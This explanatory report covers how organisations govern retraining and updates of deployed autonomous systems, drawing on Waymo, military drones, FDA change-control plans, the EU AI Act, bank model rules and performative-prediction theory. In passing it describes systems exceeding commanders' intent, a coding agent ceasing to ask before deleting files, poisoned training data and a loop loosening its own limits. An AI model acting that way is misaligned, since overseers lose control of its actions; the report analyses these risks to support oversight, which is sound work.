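# Governing how deployed autonomous systems learn: retraining, policy updates and drift from organisational intent

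## What a learning loop is and what it means to govern one

Autonomous systems are machines and programs that choose their own actions for a time without a person approving each one. Examples include robotaxis, coding agents, trading programs and some military drones. Many keep changing after they enter service through a learning loop, a repeated cycle in which developers record what happens in use, judge which behaviour was good and which was bad, change the system accordingly and release the new version.

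A fielded system is one in use, where its actions have real consequences. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in a given situation. This is different from a company's policies, which are its organisational rules. An update is any change to what the system will do. The obvious example is a change to the weights, the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts, but a rewritten prompt, a stored memory, an extra tool, a different reward or a hand-written rule also counts.

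Governing a learning loop means deciding who may make such changes, which data they may use, what the changes are for, and what evidence a new version needs before it replaces the old one. It also means noticing when a decision was wrong and reversing it. This differs from approving a finished product because no single approval lasts. In *Position*, a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) note that much of the governance of AI models so far has concentrated on checks before deployment. These checks cover only the version that was tested.

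### Once round the loop

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has published a fairly full account of its own loop in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*. The loop has three programs: a Driver that controls the car, a Simulator that generates artificial traffic, and a Critic that scores driving. Waymo builds all three from one large model, the Waymo Foundation Model. Engineers adapt that model into a big "teacher" for each job, then train a smaller "student" to imitate it, because the teachers are too large to run on a car or across hundreds of millions of simulated miles.

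The inner loop runs entirely in simulation. The Driver acts and collects rewards or penalties, and reinforcement learning adjusts its weights to make rewarded actions more likely. This works only if the simulated traffic reacts to the Driver. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) explains that in a replayed recording, the surrounding cars move the same way whatever the Driver does, so the Driver cannot learn how its own swerve affects the car behind.

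The outer loop begins on real roads. Suppose a robotaxi brakes late when a van cuts in. The car logs the event (collection), and the Critic, which examines millions of road miles a week, flags the braking as poor (scoring). Waymo then generates a better response to the same scene and adds it to the Driver's training data to produce a new version, the candidate (updating). The version on the road is the incumbent. The candidate then drives in the Simulator while the Critic checks whether the fix worked (testing).

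The next stage is the release gate, where people accept a candidate, reject it or send it back. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) refers to twelve acceptance criteria for this decision, and to a steering committee and a Safety Board that oversee it. The paper it summarises, *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), treats readiness as a risk assessment in which reviewers estimate a new deployment's residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after all the precautions. If they approve the candidate, it goes out to the cars. Monitoring then compares what happens on the road with what the reviewers predicted.

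A fleet differs most from a group of human drivers at the release stage, because an update spreads both improvements and errors to every vehicle. Waymo (2023) wrote that each update works "as if a driving lesson for one teaches the whole fleet".

All of this is the company's own account, and the loop does not catch everything. Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo had recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles after some entered closed freeway lanes and some failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Three months earlier, Waymo had used a police officer's hand signals as its example of a scene that needs the reasoning its newer models provide. Before that, the cars had trouble with stopped school buses.

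### Four ways to change a system after release

Waymo's outer loop retrains in batches, with a full review between versions. Other loops run faster and leave less time for review. The speeds below are approximate.

| Kind of learning | What changes | How quickly | Who can check first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled retraining | Weights, often all of them | Days to months | Testers and reviewers, before release |
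| Frequent reinforcement learning from live use | Weights, in small steps towards whatever users' reactions reward | Hours to days | Mostly automated tests |
| Learning during operation | Weights or other internal settings, while the system works | Seconds to hours | Nobody, except by setting limits beforehand |
| Adaptation with fixed weights | Prompts, memories, retrieved documents, tools | At once | Whoever controls what enters the prompt or memory |

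A coding assistant is an example of the second kind. Each suggestion that a programmer keeps or deletes can serve as a reward, so the assistant learns from customers while they use the product. Waymo's inner loop uses the same family of methods, but a mistake there has no consequences outside the Simulator.

The boundaries between the kinds are not sharp. Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi (2026), in *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance*, surveyed 48 ways of modifying a trained model and placed retraining on a spectrum. At the stable end, developers retrain on all the data, old and new. In the middle, they use a moving window of data, and at the adaptable end the model learns from data as it arrives. A large advantage of the stable end is that the old data protects against catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier skills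 as it acquires new ones. Goemans and colleagues say forgetting is why current large language models are mostly static once released. Soldiers would like machines that adapt during a fight, but West, Keene and colleagues, in *Tactically Adaptable Robotic Autonomous Systems and Artificial Intelligence (RASAI) as a Capability*, an article for the Australian Army Research Centre, call that unrealistic with current technology and recommend updates between engagements instead.

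A system's behaviour can change even when its model's weights stay fixed. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep gave a language model tools such as a code browser and a debugger, which enabled it to find a zero-day, a software flaw previously unknown to those who could fix it. Goemans and colleagues credit it as the first language-model agent to do so. How long such a change lasts depends on where it is made. An instruction typed into one request applies only to that request, while the same instruction kept in the production configuration shapes every later session. An organisation that sends only new weights to its release gate will miss changes to tools and instructions, which are the easiest updates to make.

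### What the loop is meant to serve

Whether an update is an improvement depends on what the organisation wants. Organisational intent has three parts: the aims the system should achieve, the limits it must respect, and the authority to change either. For a robotaxi, the aim might be a safe and reasonably quick trip, and one limit might be never to enter a closed lane. Intent also covers who has the authority to decide that trips have become too slow and that the cars should drive more assertively. If the organisation doesn't assign that authority, whoever tunes the reward makes the decision by default.

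Elise Annett and James Giordano, who write on military AI at the US National Defense University, have written several essays on this problem. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (Annett and Giordano, 2025) argues that present systems work by "recursive learning" and algorithmic feedback but cannot accurately interpret intent. People therefore have to supply the intent and keep the power to redirect or stop the machine. The paper divides this authority among system architects, who write the basic logic; commanders, who set the mission's parameters and ethical boundaries; and field supervisors, who can override or halt the system. An override is any such human correction, interruption or veto.

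In a second essay, *The Agentic Database and Military Command*, Annett and Giordano (2025) consider systems that "perceive, reason, act, and learn" with less and less human involvement in each cycle. Such a system can exceed its commander's intent by doing something that nobody programmed or anticipated, which they call "insubordination by algorithm". The phrase is slightly too strong, because insubordination means refusing an order one has understood, and a gap in the instructions is enough to cause the failure they describe.

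The most useful idea for learning loops in Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control* (2026) is to separate the parts of a system's behaviour by how often each should change. Commander's intent, policy limits and long-range objectives should change slowly, and responses to local conditions should change quickly. The essay uses notation from signal processing, in which A(*f*) is the system's activity at each frequency of change *f* and a weighting function W(*f*) encodes authority and constraint. Applying W to A gives the governed behaviour S(*f*), which preserves the slow components and strengthens or weakens the fast ones to suit the circumstances. The essay applies the scheme to no actual system and gives no way to measure A(*f*), so it is better read as an analogy than as a method. The separation itself is sound. A loop that is allowed to adjust how a car merges every week should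 not be able to change which lanes are forbidden as part of the same update. Organisations can maintain this separation with a change envelope, a set of updates approved in advance together with the tests each must pass.

### Three sources of drift

Drift is a growing gap between a system's behaviour and the organisation's intent. It can open because the world, the system or the intent changes.

West and colleagues describe a case of the first. In mid-2022 Ukrainian units were using small drones to identify Russian forces on the ground, and the Russians responded with new camouflage and decoys that confused the drones' recognition software. In the terms Afdideh and colleagues use, the camouflage and the decoys caused two different problems. Let *x* be what the camera sees and *y* the correct label, so that the joint distribution is P(*x*, *y*) = P(*y* | *x*) P(*x*). Camouflage mainly changes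 P(*x*), because a soldier in a new pattern is still a soldier but the images are unfamiliar. This is covariate shift. Decoys change P(*y* | *x*), because an outline that used to mean a vehicle now often means a dummy. This is concept drift. Monitoring software can often detect covariate shift from the inputs alone. Repairing concept drift typically requires newly labelled examples, which are expensive, and in this case somebody would have to establish which vehicles were real.

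The system can also change when its environment has not. Goemans and colleagues warn that a model that keeps learning could lose its safety training by accident, or that malicious users could feed it poisoned data. For example, a coding agent that used to ask before deleting files might stop asking after training that rewarded only finished tasks.

The intent behind a system can change, as with a robot that clears routes for troops. West and colleagues imagine a new threat assessment that leads commanders to put speed ahead of stealth. If the robot keeps creeping forward as before, its behaviour is now wrong. Afdideh and colleagues use the term "alignment drift" more broadly, for cases where safety or cultural standards shift but the model doesn't change. Sensor data may not reveal these shifts, so the people who run the loop have to hear about the new intent from whoever has the authority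 to change it.

### Why not freeze the system?

Even if updates are risky, keeping one approved version unchanged can leave a system unable to do its job, as the camouflage case shows. When new camouflage patterns stopped drones from finding Russian positions, Ukrainian soldiers worked with remote volunteer technicians, who retrained the recognition model on fresh images of the patterns. A software patch fixed the problem within days.

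West and colleagues add an exercise in which US Marines got past an AI surveillance system by somersaulting, hiding under cardboard boxes and walking in single file, none of which resembled the human movement in its training data. They argue that overnight retraining would have made the same tricks fail on later days, which is plausible, but the exercise did not test it. They also describe a jammer locked to its certified settings, which becomes useless once the enemy's drones change frequency. They want useful updates to arrive within 24 to 48 hours of a new observation. They are arguing for a new army capability and chose these briefly told cases to support it, but armies at war do seem to agree with them. Ukraine's defence minister confirmed in March 2026 that battlefield data trains the targeting models in Delta, the country's command-and-control platform, according to *How to Prevent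 the Guernica of AI*, a paper from the European policy think tank cep.

War is an extreme case because an opponent is trying to make the model stale. Civilian models go stale even without an opponent, as user behaviour, regulations and data move away from what the model learned. Afdideh and colleagues note that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk framework therefore treats failure to monitor for drift as a safety threat in itself.

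Updating quickly also created risks in Ukraine. West and colleagues point out that improvised patches like these can bypass quality assurance, and that units dealing separately with local technicians could end up with drones configured inconsistently. They want fast updates to be made within a formal technical process.

### A loop that confirms itself

The argument for updating assumes that field experience brings in information from outside the system, but Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, doubt that it always will. They describe a commander who receives information that an AI system has already ranked and filtered. Because the system performs well, people question it less. After an operation, reports of its effects come back through the same data systems that informed the decision, and staff infer the outcome when they should observe it. Proper checking takes time, and the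 tool was adopted for speed, so it is tempting to skip the check. Commanders may then judge success by "model coherence" instead of ground truth, and the decision loop becomes "self-referential", reinforcing its own assumptions and passing on its errors.

Annett and Giordano's argument about command decisions also applies easily to retraining. Suppose a drone's recogniser mistakes a decoy for a vehicle. After the strike, the same recogniser examines the footage, finds no vehicle and logs one as destroyed. That record enters the training data as a confirmed hit. The next version is more confident in classifying decoys as vehicles, and a test built from the same records shows an improvement, even though the strike destroyed only a decoy.

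The essay argues this but documents no loop that closed on itself in this way, and it does not estimate how often this happens. Measuring it would mean taking a sample of outcomes the loop had already scored, independently establishing what had happened, and checking whether the gap between the scores and those findings grew from one version to the next.

The second part of *Losing the Loop* proposes meaningful human involvement as the remedy. Annett and Giordano define this as a sustained ability to understand, allow, challenge or override the system's outputs, either at the point of decision or earlier through its design. They propose mandatory human checkpoints at set thresholds of escalation, transparent outputs and decision logs that auditors can inspect. These help only if the person at the checkpoint has another source of information. A reviewer who sees only the system's own account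 is in the same position as the commander in part one.

Waymo acknowledges a similar problem, that without a strong Critic the Driver risks "grading its own homework". Yet the Driver, the Simulator and the Critic all descend from one foundation model. If that model represents some kind of scene badly, the Driver could mishandle it, the Simulator could make it look ordinary and the Critic could miss it. Waymo's account of the three programs includes no figures on how often their errors coincide. Evidence from outside the three programs, such as crash records, offers better protection. Waymo reports a more than ten-fold reduction in serious-injury crashes compared with human drivers. The comparison is the company's own, but a collision can be counted whether or not the Critic flagged the driving that led to it.

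## Stating the intent and fixing what an update may change

Outside evidence such as crash records is useful only if the organisation has decided beforehand which outcomes it wants and which it will not accept. Most statements of intent start out too vague to specify either. Suppose an electricity company owns a drone that photographs pylons and flags cracked insulators, the ceramic or glass parts that keep current out of the steel. The directors may reasonably want it to "inspect the lines safely and cheaply", but that goal is too vague to give testers grounds for rejecting a candidate update.

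### From a wish to a test

The company has to rank its aims, because an update often improves one and worsens another. Suppose it puts public safety first, then finding cracks, then avoiding false alarms, then speed. Under this ranking, a gain in speed counts only if safety and crack detection have held up. Giving each aim a weight and adding everything up would be easier, and developers who train with a reward often do something like this, but in a sum, inspecting enough extra pylons per day would outweigh a near miss.

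Some requirements should be kept out of the ranking. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of research on robots and other AI systems that act physically, distinguishes safety preferences, which rank the feasible behaviours by risk, from safety constraints, which are non-negotiable. "Keep further from buildings where possible" is a preference, while "Never fly within 30 metres of a member of the public" is a constraint that holds even if breaking it would let the system inspect more pylons. The survey adds that a task-completion rate mixes safe successes with those achieved through unsafe behaviour, so testers have to count them separately.

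A limit also has to be measurable with the data the company has. Suppose the crack detector finds 95% of the cracked insulators in a test set. If the set contains 200 of them, the sampling error is about three percentage points either way, so the company can't enforce a rule against one-point drops. It would need about 2,000 to bring the error down to one point. A rule that something must never happen is even harder to verify. After 3,000 test flights without a breach of the 30-metre rule, the true rate could still be as high as one flight in 1,000. Testing alone can't show that the system will always obey a prohibition, so the company also has to enforce it in flight.

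Every limit holds only under certain conditions. The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) requires teams that buy a civilian robot to identify how military conditions differ from those it was designed for, and to test for drops in performance. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, applies a similar idea to statistical models. Under its *Model risk management principles for banks* (SS1/23, 2023), banks should record each model's "operating boundaries", the range of data from which they estimated it, and assume that the risk is higher beyond them.

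For the drone, the result might look like this:

| What the company wants | What a tester checks | What an update may change | Who may alter the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| No harm to the public | No flight within 30 m of anyone outside the crew | Nothing | Safety board |
| Flights only in tested conditions | Daylight, wind below 10 m/s | Nothing | Safety board, after new flight trials |
| Cracks found | At least 93% of 2,000 cracked insulators, after allowing for sampling error | The crack detector's weights | Head of inspection |
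| Few false alarms | No more than 12 per 100 pylons | The crack detector's weights | Head of inspection |
| Quick inspections | Pylons per day, compared only if everything above holds | The order of visits | Operations manager |

The developers who train the detector do not appear in the last column, because if they could lower the 93% to 90%, they could pass a candidate that had just failed. The PRA similarly expects a bank's board to set the limits on model use and the thresholds for acceptable performance. It also expects each bank to have criteria for judging whether a change is material, and to name the people or committees who approve models.

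### Keeping the fixed parts fixed

Retraining can change a neural network's behaviour even where a table lists "nothing" as what an update may change. If a drone uses one network both to find cracks and to steer, retraining it on photographs of cracks can alter how close the drone flies to people, because both tasks use the same weights. Freezing some of the weights only partly prevents this, because frozen layers receive different inputs when earlier layers change. A safer design puts the prohibition in separate code that is excluded from training and checks each command before it reaches the motors.

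The same reasoning applies to software agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) calls for "privilege minimization outside the generative model", which means restricting an agent through the permissions that the surrounding software gives it. A coding agent without credentials for the production database can't delete it, whatever the agent has learned. The paper also argues that a provider's basic task is to make a full inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. That inventory would be a good starting point for deciding what an update may change.

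A rule kept in separate code can still fail if something it depends on fails. The 30-metre rule works only if the drone recognises people. If an update retrains the person recogniser and makes it worse, the company has weakened the rule without editing it. The recogniser therefore has to be kept unchanged too, or have strict tests of its own.

The company also has to decide what the system does when the code blocks a command. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* notes that stopping can be unsafe for robots that are balancing or carrying a load, and a drone that cuts its motors above a road may do more damage than the blocked command would have done. Training should also not change the fallback, perhaps to climb and hover.

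### A change envelope for medical devices

Once the company knows what is fixed, it can approve some changes to the rest in advance. Medicine has a detailed model for such a change envelope. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires a new submission before a manufacturer changes a device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness, which would make frequent retraining slow and expensive. In December 2022 Congress gave manufacturers another route, the predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews together with the device. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2024) describes the three parts a plan should contain, and the version reissued in August 2025 keeps them (FDA, 2025).

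The *description of modifications* lists the planned changes. The FDA wants only a limited number, each specific enough for the manufacturer to verify. The manufacturer states whether people or software will make each change, how often, and whether it will apply to every device or only to those at some hospitals. Retraining on more data of the same kind and accepting images from additional scanner models usually qualify, but changing the device's intended use does not.

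The *modification protocol* describes how the manufacturer will carry out each change. It covers data, retraining, performance evaluation and release, and sets the acceptance criteria in advance. The manufacturer keeps the test data separate from training and compares each new version with both the original device and the latest modified one. If a version fails, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release the change. The manufacturer may repeat the test only if an investigation finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan, which makes it harder to keep testing until something passes.

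The *impact assessment* compares the benefits and risks of each change alone, then describes how the changes affect one another and their combined effect. It also covers effects on the device's hardware and its other software.

One of the FDA's examples is a monitor that sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain it to reduce false alarms while keeping its sensitivity within a set margin of the original device's. A version that meets both conditions can be released without a new submission. In a second scenario, the retrained model also predicts instability before it begins, and the manufacturer wants to advertise this. It would need a new submission to do so, even though the model has improved, because the plan contained no method for testing predictions.

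These examples are hypothetical, so they show how the FDA reasons but not how well approved plans work in hospitals. The guidance is not binding, but an approved plan is enforceable. If a manufacturer does not or cannot follow the plan, the FDA generally treats the device as adulterated and misbranded and can seize it or seek an injunction. Changing the plan generally requires another submission, so developers can't expand the range of permitted changes on their own.

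The approach suits scheduled retraining better than learning during operation. The FDA is willing to consider automatic updates and suggests that manufacturers define "boundaries or guardrails" for them. However, it has less experience with these and advises manufacturers to discuss their plans with it early.

### Europe's "substantial modification"

The EU AI Act similarly distinguishes planned changes from unplanned ones. A high-risk system, such as software that ranks job applicants, must pass a conformity assessment before the provider sells it. Under Article 3(23), a later change is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not foresee or plan it in that assessment and the change affects the system's compliance or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed it. Article 43(4) then requires a new assessment, but for systems that continue to learn, it exempts changes that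 the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation.

Article 15(4) also requires providers of systems that keep learning to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, which the FDA's three parts do not single out. The drone recogniser that trains on its own mistaken hits has this problem, although the Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes.

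The largest difference between the FDA's approach and the AI Act's is who checks the planned changes. The FDA reviews the plan. Under the AI Act, many providers, including those of most recruitment software, assess their own systems, so nobody outside the company has to agree that the list of foreseen changes is sensible. A provider could write a very broad list. The Act's requirement to describe how the system will remain compliant limits this somewhat, but it is less specific than a protocol with named comparisons and acceptance criteria.

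Agents make the line harder to draw. Nannini and colleagues read the Act's phrase "adaptiveness after deployment" as covering accumulated memory and learning from the prompt, so an agent with fixed weights can still change in legally relevant ways. They found that by early 2026 the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents or on behaviour that changes while a system runs. They conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable drift cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. That seems right, because a provider that cannot tell how an agent has changed cannot show that it foresaw the change.

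The Act as adopted in 2024 applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Providers need to check the amended text for the date that applies to them.

### Models that recalibrate themselves

An envelope is easiest to apply when each update is a distinct event. Some bank models instead recalculate their own parameters as data arrives, and no single recalculation is large enough to look like a change. *PS6/23* (2023), the response by the regulator, the PRA, to comments on its draft principles, warns that small recalibrations could add up to a material change that nobody had tested. Some banks had objected that recalculating the test results automatically would take too much computing power, especially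 for trading algorithms.

The final principles are a compromise that lets banks use models that recalibrate themselves without running the full set of tests after every adjustment. Banks should still test a model once its changes have become material over time, by comparing its outputs from before and after the changes with actual outcomes. These expectations took effect in May 2024 for banks that use their own models to calculate their capital requirements. An amendment in the PRA's *Appendices to LIAF01/26* (2026) left them unchanged.

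A little arithmetic shows why accumulation matters. Let *s*ₖ be the share of cracks that the drone's detector finds after *k* updates, and let *m* be the largest loss the company will accept. If testers compare each candidate only with the incumbent, the rule is

*s*ₖ ≥ *s*ₖ₋₁ − *m*

and after *k* updates the total loss can reach *km*. If they also compare it with a reference version, a fixed and fully reviewed earlier version, the rule becomes

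*s*ₖ ≥ *s*₀ − *m*

and the total loss cannot exceed *m*. Suppose *m* is two points and each monthly retraining costs 0.4. Under the incumbent rule every candidate passes, and in ten months detection falls from 95% to 91%. With the reference version's 95% as the baseline and a point allowed for sampling error, the third retraining fails.

The PRA returned to this problem in October 2025, when its staff met 21 firms to discuss machine learning. The slides, *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (PRA, 2025), report that banks often monitored riskier models more frequently but mostly had no numerical limits in their policies. The staff thought that six-monthly checks might be too rare for a model that recalibrates itself, and recommended keeping a running total of changes that are individually immaterial. This was their current thinking, not a new rule, but a running total takes little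 effort to keep and would suit the drone as well as a bank.

### Could intent be a weighting function?

All these schemes put limits on updates. Annett and Giordano's essay in Breaking Defense proposes shaping the system's behaviour continuously, an approach they call SYNTHComm (Synthesized Command and Control). They argue that by the time an officer approves or vetoes a strike, software has already positioned forces and prioritised targets, leaving the officer few real choices. Approving every earlier step would sacrifice the speed that makes the software attractive, so they would encode the commander's intent in advance.

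In their scheme, the weighting *W*(*f*) turns the system's slow and fast activity, *A*(*f*), into the governed behaviour *S*(*f*). In ordinary signal processing the relation would be

*S*(*f*) = *W*(*f*) *A*(*f*)

so a weight of one leaves a component alone, a weight near zero suppresses it and a weight above one amplifies it. The essay is inconsistent about what the symbols mean. In the main text *S* is the system's actual behaviour and *f* is how fast behaviour changes, whereas in a figure caption *S* stands for supervisory constraints and *f* for variation in operating conditions. An engineer would need to settle this before calculating anything.

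We can apply the main text's version to the drone's sideways position. The route along the power line is a slow component, and corrections for gusts are fast ones. An engineer could choose a *W* that passes the route and damps the quickest corrections, so the drone would fly more smoothly. Such filters are common in control engineering.

But most of what the company cares about has little to do with how fast the drone's position changes. This *W* would pass the low-frequency signal of a drone drifting slowly towards people in a garden, and suppress the high-frequency signal of a sudden swerve to avoid a bird. It is also unclear what spectrum a single yes-or-no decision would have, and many of the most important decisions in a military system are yes-or-no.

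Annett and Giordano want the weights to vary with mission priorities, acceptable risk and conditions. They are working on this with fuzzy logic, which lets a condition be partly true so that control can shift by degrees. A weighting *W*(*f*, *c*), where *c* includes the drone's location, could contain the 30-metre rule. Somebody would still have to write that rule and choose the number, as for the table above, and the frequency *f* would contribute very little. *W* would also have to be one of the fixed parts, because a learning loop that could adjust *W* could loosen its own limits.

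A fair trial would first give two engineering teams the same written intent and have each derive *W* independently. If the two systems then behaved differently in the same simulated missions, *W* would depend on the engineers as well as the commander. Next, the teams would run the missions with *W*, without it, and with a plain rule checker in its place, counting breaches and completed tasks. The missions would include both slow drifts into forbidden areas and emergencies that demand a fast reaction. The teams would also change one item of intent, such as the minimum distance from people, and check whether only the relevant behaviour changed. If the rule checker did just as well, the frequency model would be unnecessary.

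Annett and Giordano's point about timing still holds without the mathematics, because early choices narrow later ones. The drone's separate code should therefore check the planned route before take-off as well as each command in flight.

### Three updates to the inspection drone

Suppose the company has approved an envelope with one planned modification: developers may retrain the crack detector once a month on new photographs from the existing camera. The protocol requires an engineer to climb the pylon and examine an insulator before anyone labels it as cracked or sound. The reference version finds 95% of cracks and raises 12 false alarms per 100 pylons.

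In an update that stays within the permitted changes, the developers retrain the detector to reduce false alarms, much as in the FDA's patient-monitor example. The candidate raises 8 false alarms per 100 pylons and finds 94.6% of cracks. After allowing one percentage point for sampling error, the detection rate is at least 93.6%, above the 93% floor. The developers followed the protocol and changed nothing else, so the candidate can pass the release gate without going back to the safety board.

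Adding a thermal camera so that the drone can find overheating joints is outside the envelope. In a similar example from the FDA, the maker of software for examining skin lesions needs a new submission to use a thermographic camera that its plan did not mention. Good early results would not bring the drone's camera inside the envelope, because the company has no limits for joint detection and no test set to measure it with. The camera also adds weight, so the earlier flight trials no longer show that the drone is safe in a wind of 10 m/s. The safety board and the head of inspection must both approve this update.

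A borderline case arises after a storm, when the climbing engineers are busy with repairs and the developers run the monthly retraining with labels that two experts assign to the insulators from photographs. The modification is on the approved list, the camera is the same and the candidate model scores 95%. The FDA gives a similar example, in which a manufacturer retrains ventilator software as planned but has to use a different reference standard (the procedure that establishes the correct answer). The FDA requires a new submission because the manufacturer made an approved change without following the approved protocol.

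That changes what the 95% means. Suppose one real crack in ten does not show in photographs. The experts miss those cracks, and so does the detector. It then finds 95% of the visible 90%, or 85.5% of all cracks, but its score does not fall. The developers cannot rule this out from the photographs, and they have an interest in releasing their work, so the head of inspection should decide. Until then, the update counts as outside the envelope. The quickest way to settle this is to send climbers to a random sample of the insulators that the experts labelled as sound and count the cracks they find.

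## Choosing which field data the system may learn from

Climbers who check a random sample of insulators can correct the labels on the drone's photographs, but they can't supply photographs of pylons it never visited. If the company lets the route planner learn where cracks turn up, the planner will send the drone back to those places, and most of the next training set will come from there. Almost all field data have this problem, because the system that learns from the data also helped determine what they contain.

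### Records that follow the patrols

Suppose a port uses drones to patrol two sectors where incidents such as break-ins are equally common. Because of where guards used to walk, the records show 60 incidents in the east and 40 in the west. The software sends every patrol to the sector with more recorded incidents, and the drones there log 10 a day. After ten days the records show 160 and 40, so the east's share has risen from 60% to 80%. The west's total hasn't changed only because no drone went there. Retraining on these records strengthens the software's false prediction that incidents are more common in the east. The software would still get a perfect score on a test of predicting where the next incident will be logged, because incidents are logged only where it sends drones.

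Sending some patrols to both sectors doesn't necessarily solve this. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models an officer who visits one of two districts each day, choosing by a lottery weighted by past records. The records are represented by an urn of red and black balls, with one colour for each district. The officer draws a ball, visits the matching district, puts the ball back and, if there is a crime to log, adds another of the same colour.

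When the two districts have the same crime rate, the share of red balls settles at a random value drawn from a beta distribution whose parameters are the starting counts. Starting from 60 and 40, that value usually lies between 50% and 70%, and more years of patrolling do not bring it closer to the true 50%. The result is worse when the crime rates differ slightly. If the officer finds crime on 10% of visits to one district and 11% of visits to the other, all patrols eventually go to the second. An officer who chose districts by tossing a fair coin would learn both rates correctly.

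Residents' reports help because they arrive whether or not an officer is nearby. Ensign and colleagues simulated patrols in two districts using estimates of drug use in Oakland. The busier district should have received 56.7% of the patrols, but it ended up with all of them when the records contained only what officers discovered. If residents' reports have equal weight, the paper's formula gives about 60%. This is much closer, but the formula assumes that residents everywhere report crime at the true rate, and there is considerable evidence that they don't.

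The paper's remedy is to discount discoveries from places the software favours. If the software sends officers to a district on 90% of days, it should discard 90% of the crimes they discover there. Dividing each record by the probability of the visit that produced it has the same effect and wastes less data. Neither method would help the port until it adds some random exploration, because the probability of visiting the west is zero.

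Suppose it sets aside one day in five for a sector chosen by coin toss. Over 100 days the drones patrol the east on about 90 days and the west on 10, and log 900 and 100 incidents. Dividing each count by the share of days patrolled, 0.9 and 0.1, gives 1,000 for both sectors, which correctly shows that they are equal. The exploration moves ten days of patrols away from the favoured sector. The western estimate is also less precise, with a chance error of about 10%, compared with 3% for the east.

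Random exploration has to stay within the limits the organisation has already fixed, because some random actions could hurt people. A robotaxi company can vary which of two safe routes a car takes, but it shouldn't make the car brake late at random to find out what happens.

### When retraining settles and when it runs away

A prediction that changes the outcome it predicts is called *performative*. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) worked out the conditions under which repeated retraining converges with this kind of feedback.

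The port again gives a simple case. Let θₜ be the forecast of incidents logged per day in one sector after *t* retrainings. Routine patrols log *a* incidents whatever the forecast, and each incident in the forecast attracts enough extra patrols to log another ε. Retraining sets the next forecast to whatever the records now show:

θₜ₊₁ = *a* + εθₜ

With *a* = 10 and ε = 0.5, a forecast that starts at zero rises to 10, 15, 17.5 and 18.75, and eventually settles at 20, because each retraining halves the remaining distance. With ε = 1.2, it rises to 10, 22, 36.4 and 53.7, and keeps growing until the port runs out of drones or incidents.

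The general result covers models with many parameters and needs three quantities. The first, ε, limits how far the distribution of the data can move when the model's parameters change by one unit. The second, β, limits how quickly the gradient of the loss can change as the parameters or the data change. The third, γ, is the least curvature the loss can have. Retraining converges to a single stable model if

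ε < γ/β

and each round multiplies the distance from that model by at most εβ/γ. For the port, with half the squared error as the loss, β and γ both equal 1, which gives the condition ε < 1. Perdomo and colleagues also proved that if any one of the three assumptions fails, there are cases in which retraining never converges.

The theorem doesn't guarantee anything for neural networks, because their losses generally lack this minimum curvature. It also assumes that the same model always produces the same data, but the world usually changes for other reasons too. The theorem is still useful because it shows the value of measuring how much the data change when the model does. An organisation can estimate this by running two versions of the model in similar places over the same weeks and comparing the records.

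Keeping older data in the training set can help retraining converge. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that retraining on earlier snapshots as well as the newest one converges for a wider class of problems. The port's equation suggests that this works when forecasts deter incidents, which makes ε negative. At −1.2, the forecast swings ever more widely, but training on the last two datasets together damps the swings, and the forecast settles at about 4.5. At +1.2, pooling the two datasets slows the forecast's growth but doesn't stop it.

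A loop that has settled can still be wrong. The port's forecast of 20 matches the records exactly, but half of those incidents were recorded only because the forecast led to extra patrols. The forecast would mislead anyone who used it to compare this sector with another.

Choosing the model with the lowest error once feedback is included can be worse for the people involved. Perdomo and colleagues mention a bank that charges riskier applicants more interest, which makes them more likely to default. Their formulas for a biased coin with similar feedback can be applied to the bank. Suppose 70% of a group would default if the bank forecast 50%, and each percentage point added to the forecast raises the true rate by 0.2 points. Retraining settles at a forecast of 75%, and 75% then default. The forecast with the lowest average squared error is about 83%, although only 77% default. Its error is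 lower because pushing the group closer to certain default makes each outcome easier to predict. A bank that wants its loans repaid shouldn't use prediction error as its only aim.

Perdomo and colleagues showed that, under some further conditions, the stable model and the lowest-error model are close together when feedback is weak. Without those conditions, they can be far apart. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives examples in which the stable model is arbitrarily worse than the best one, and refers to another in which retraining converges to the model with the highest loss.

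### Patients whom the model helped to save

When doctors act on a model's warning and prevent deaths, the hospital's records can make the warning look mistaken. Suppose 40 of every 100 intensive-care patients with a certain pattern of test results die under ordinary care. A model flags any patient whose estimated risk exceeds 30%, doctors respond, and their treatment prevents half of these deaths. The records now show 20 deaths per 100, so a model retrained on them estimates a 20% risk and stops flagging the pattern. Deaths return to 40 per 100, and the next retraining restores the alert. If the hospital always trains on the latest records alone, the alert will keep switching on and off.

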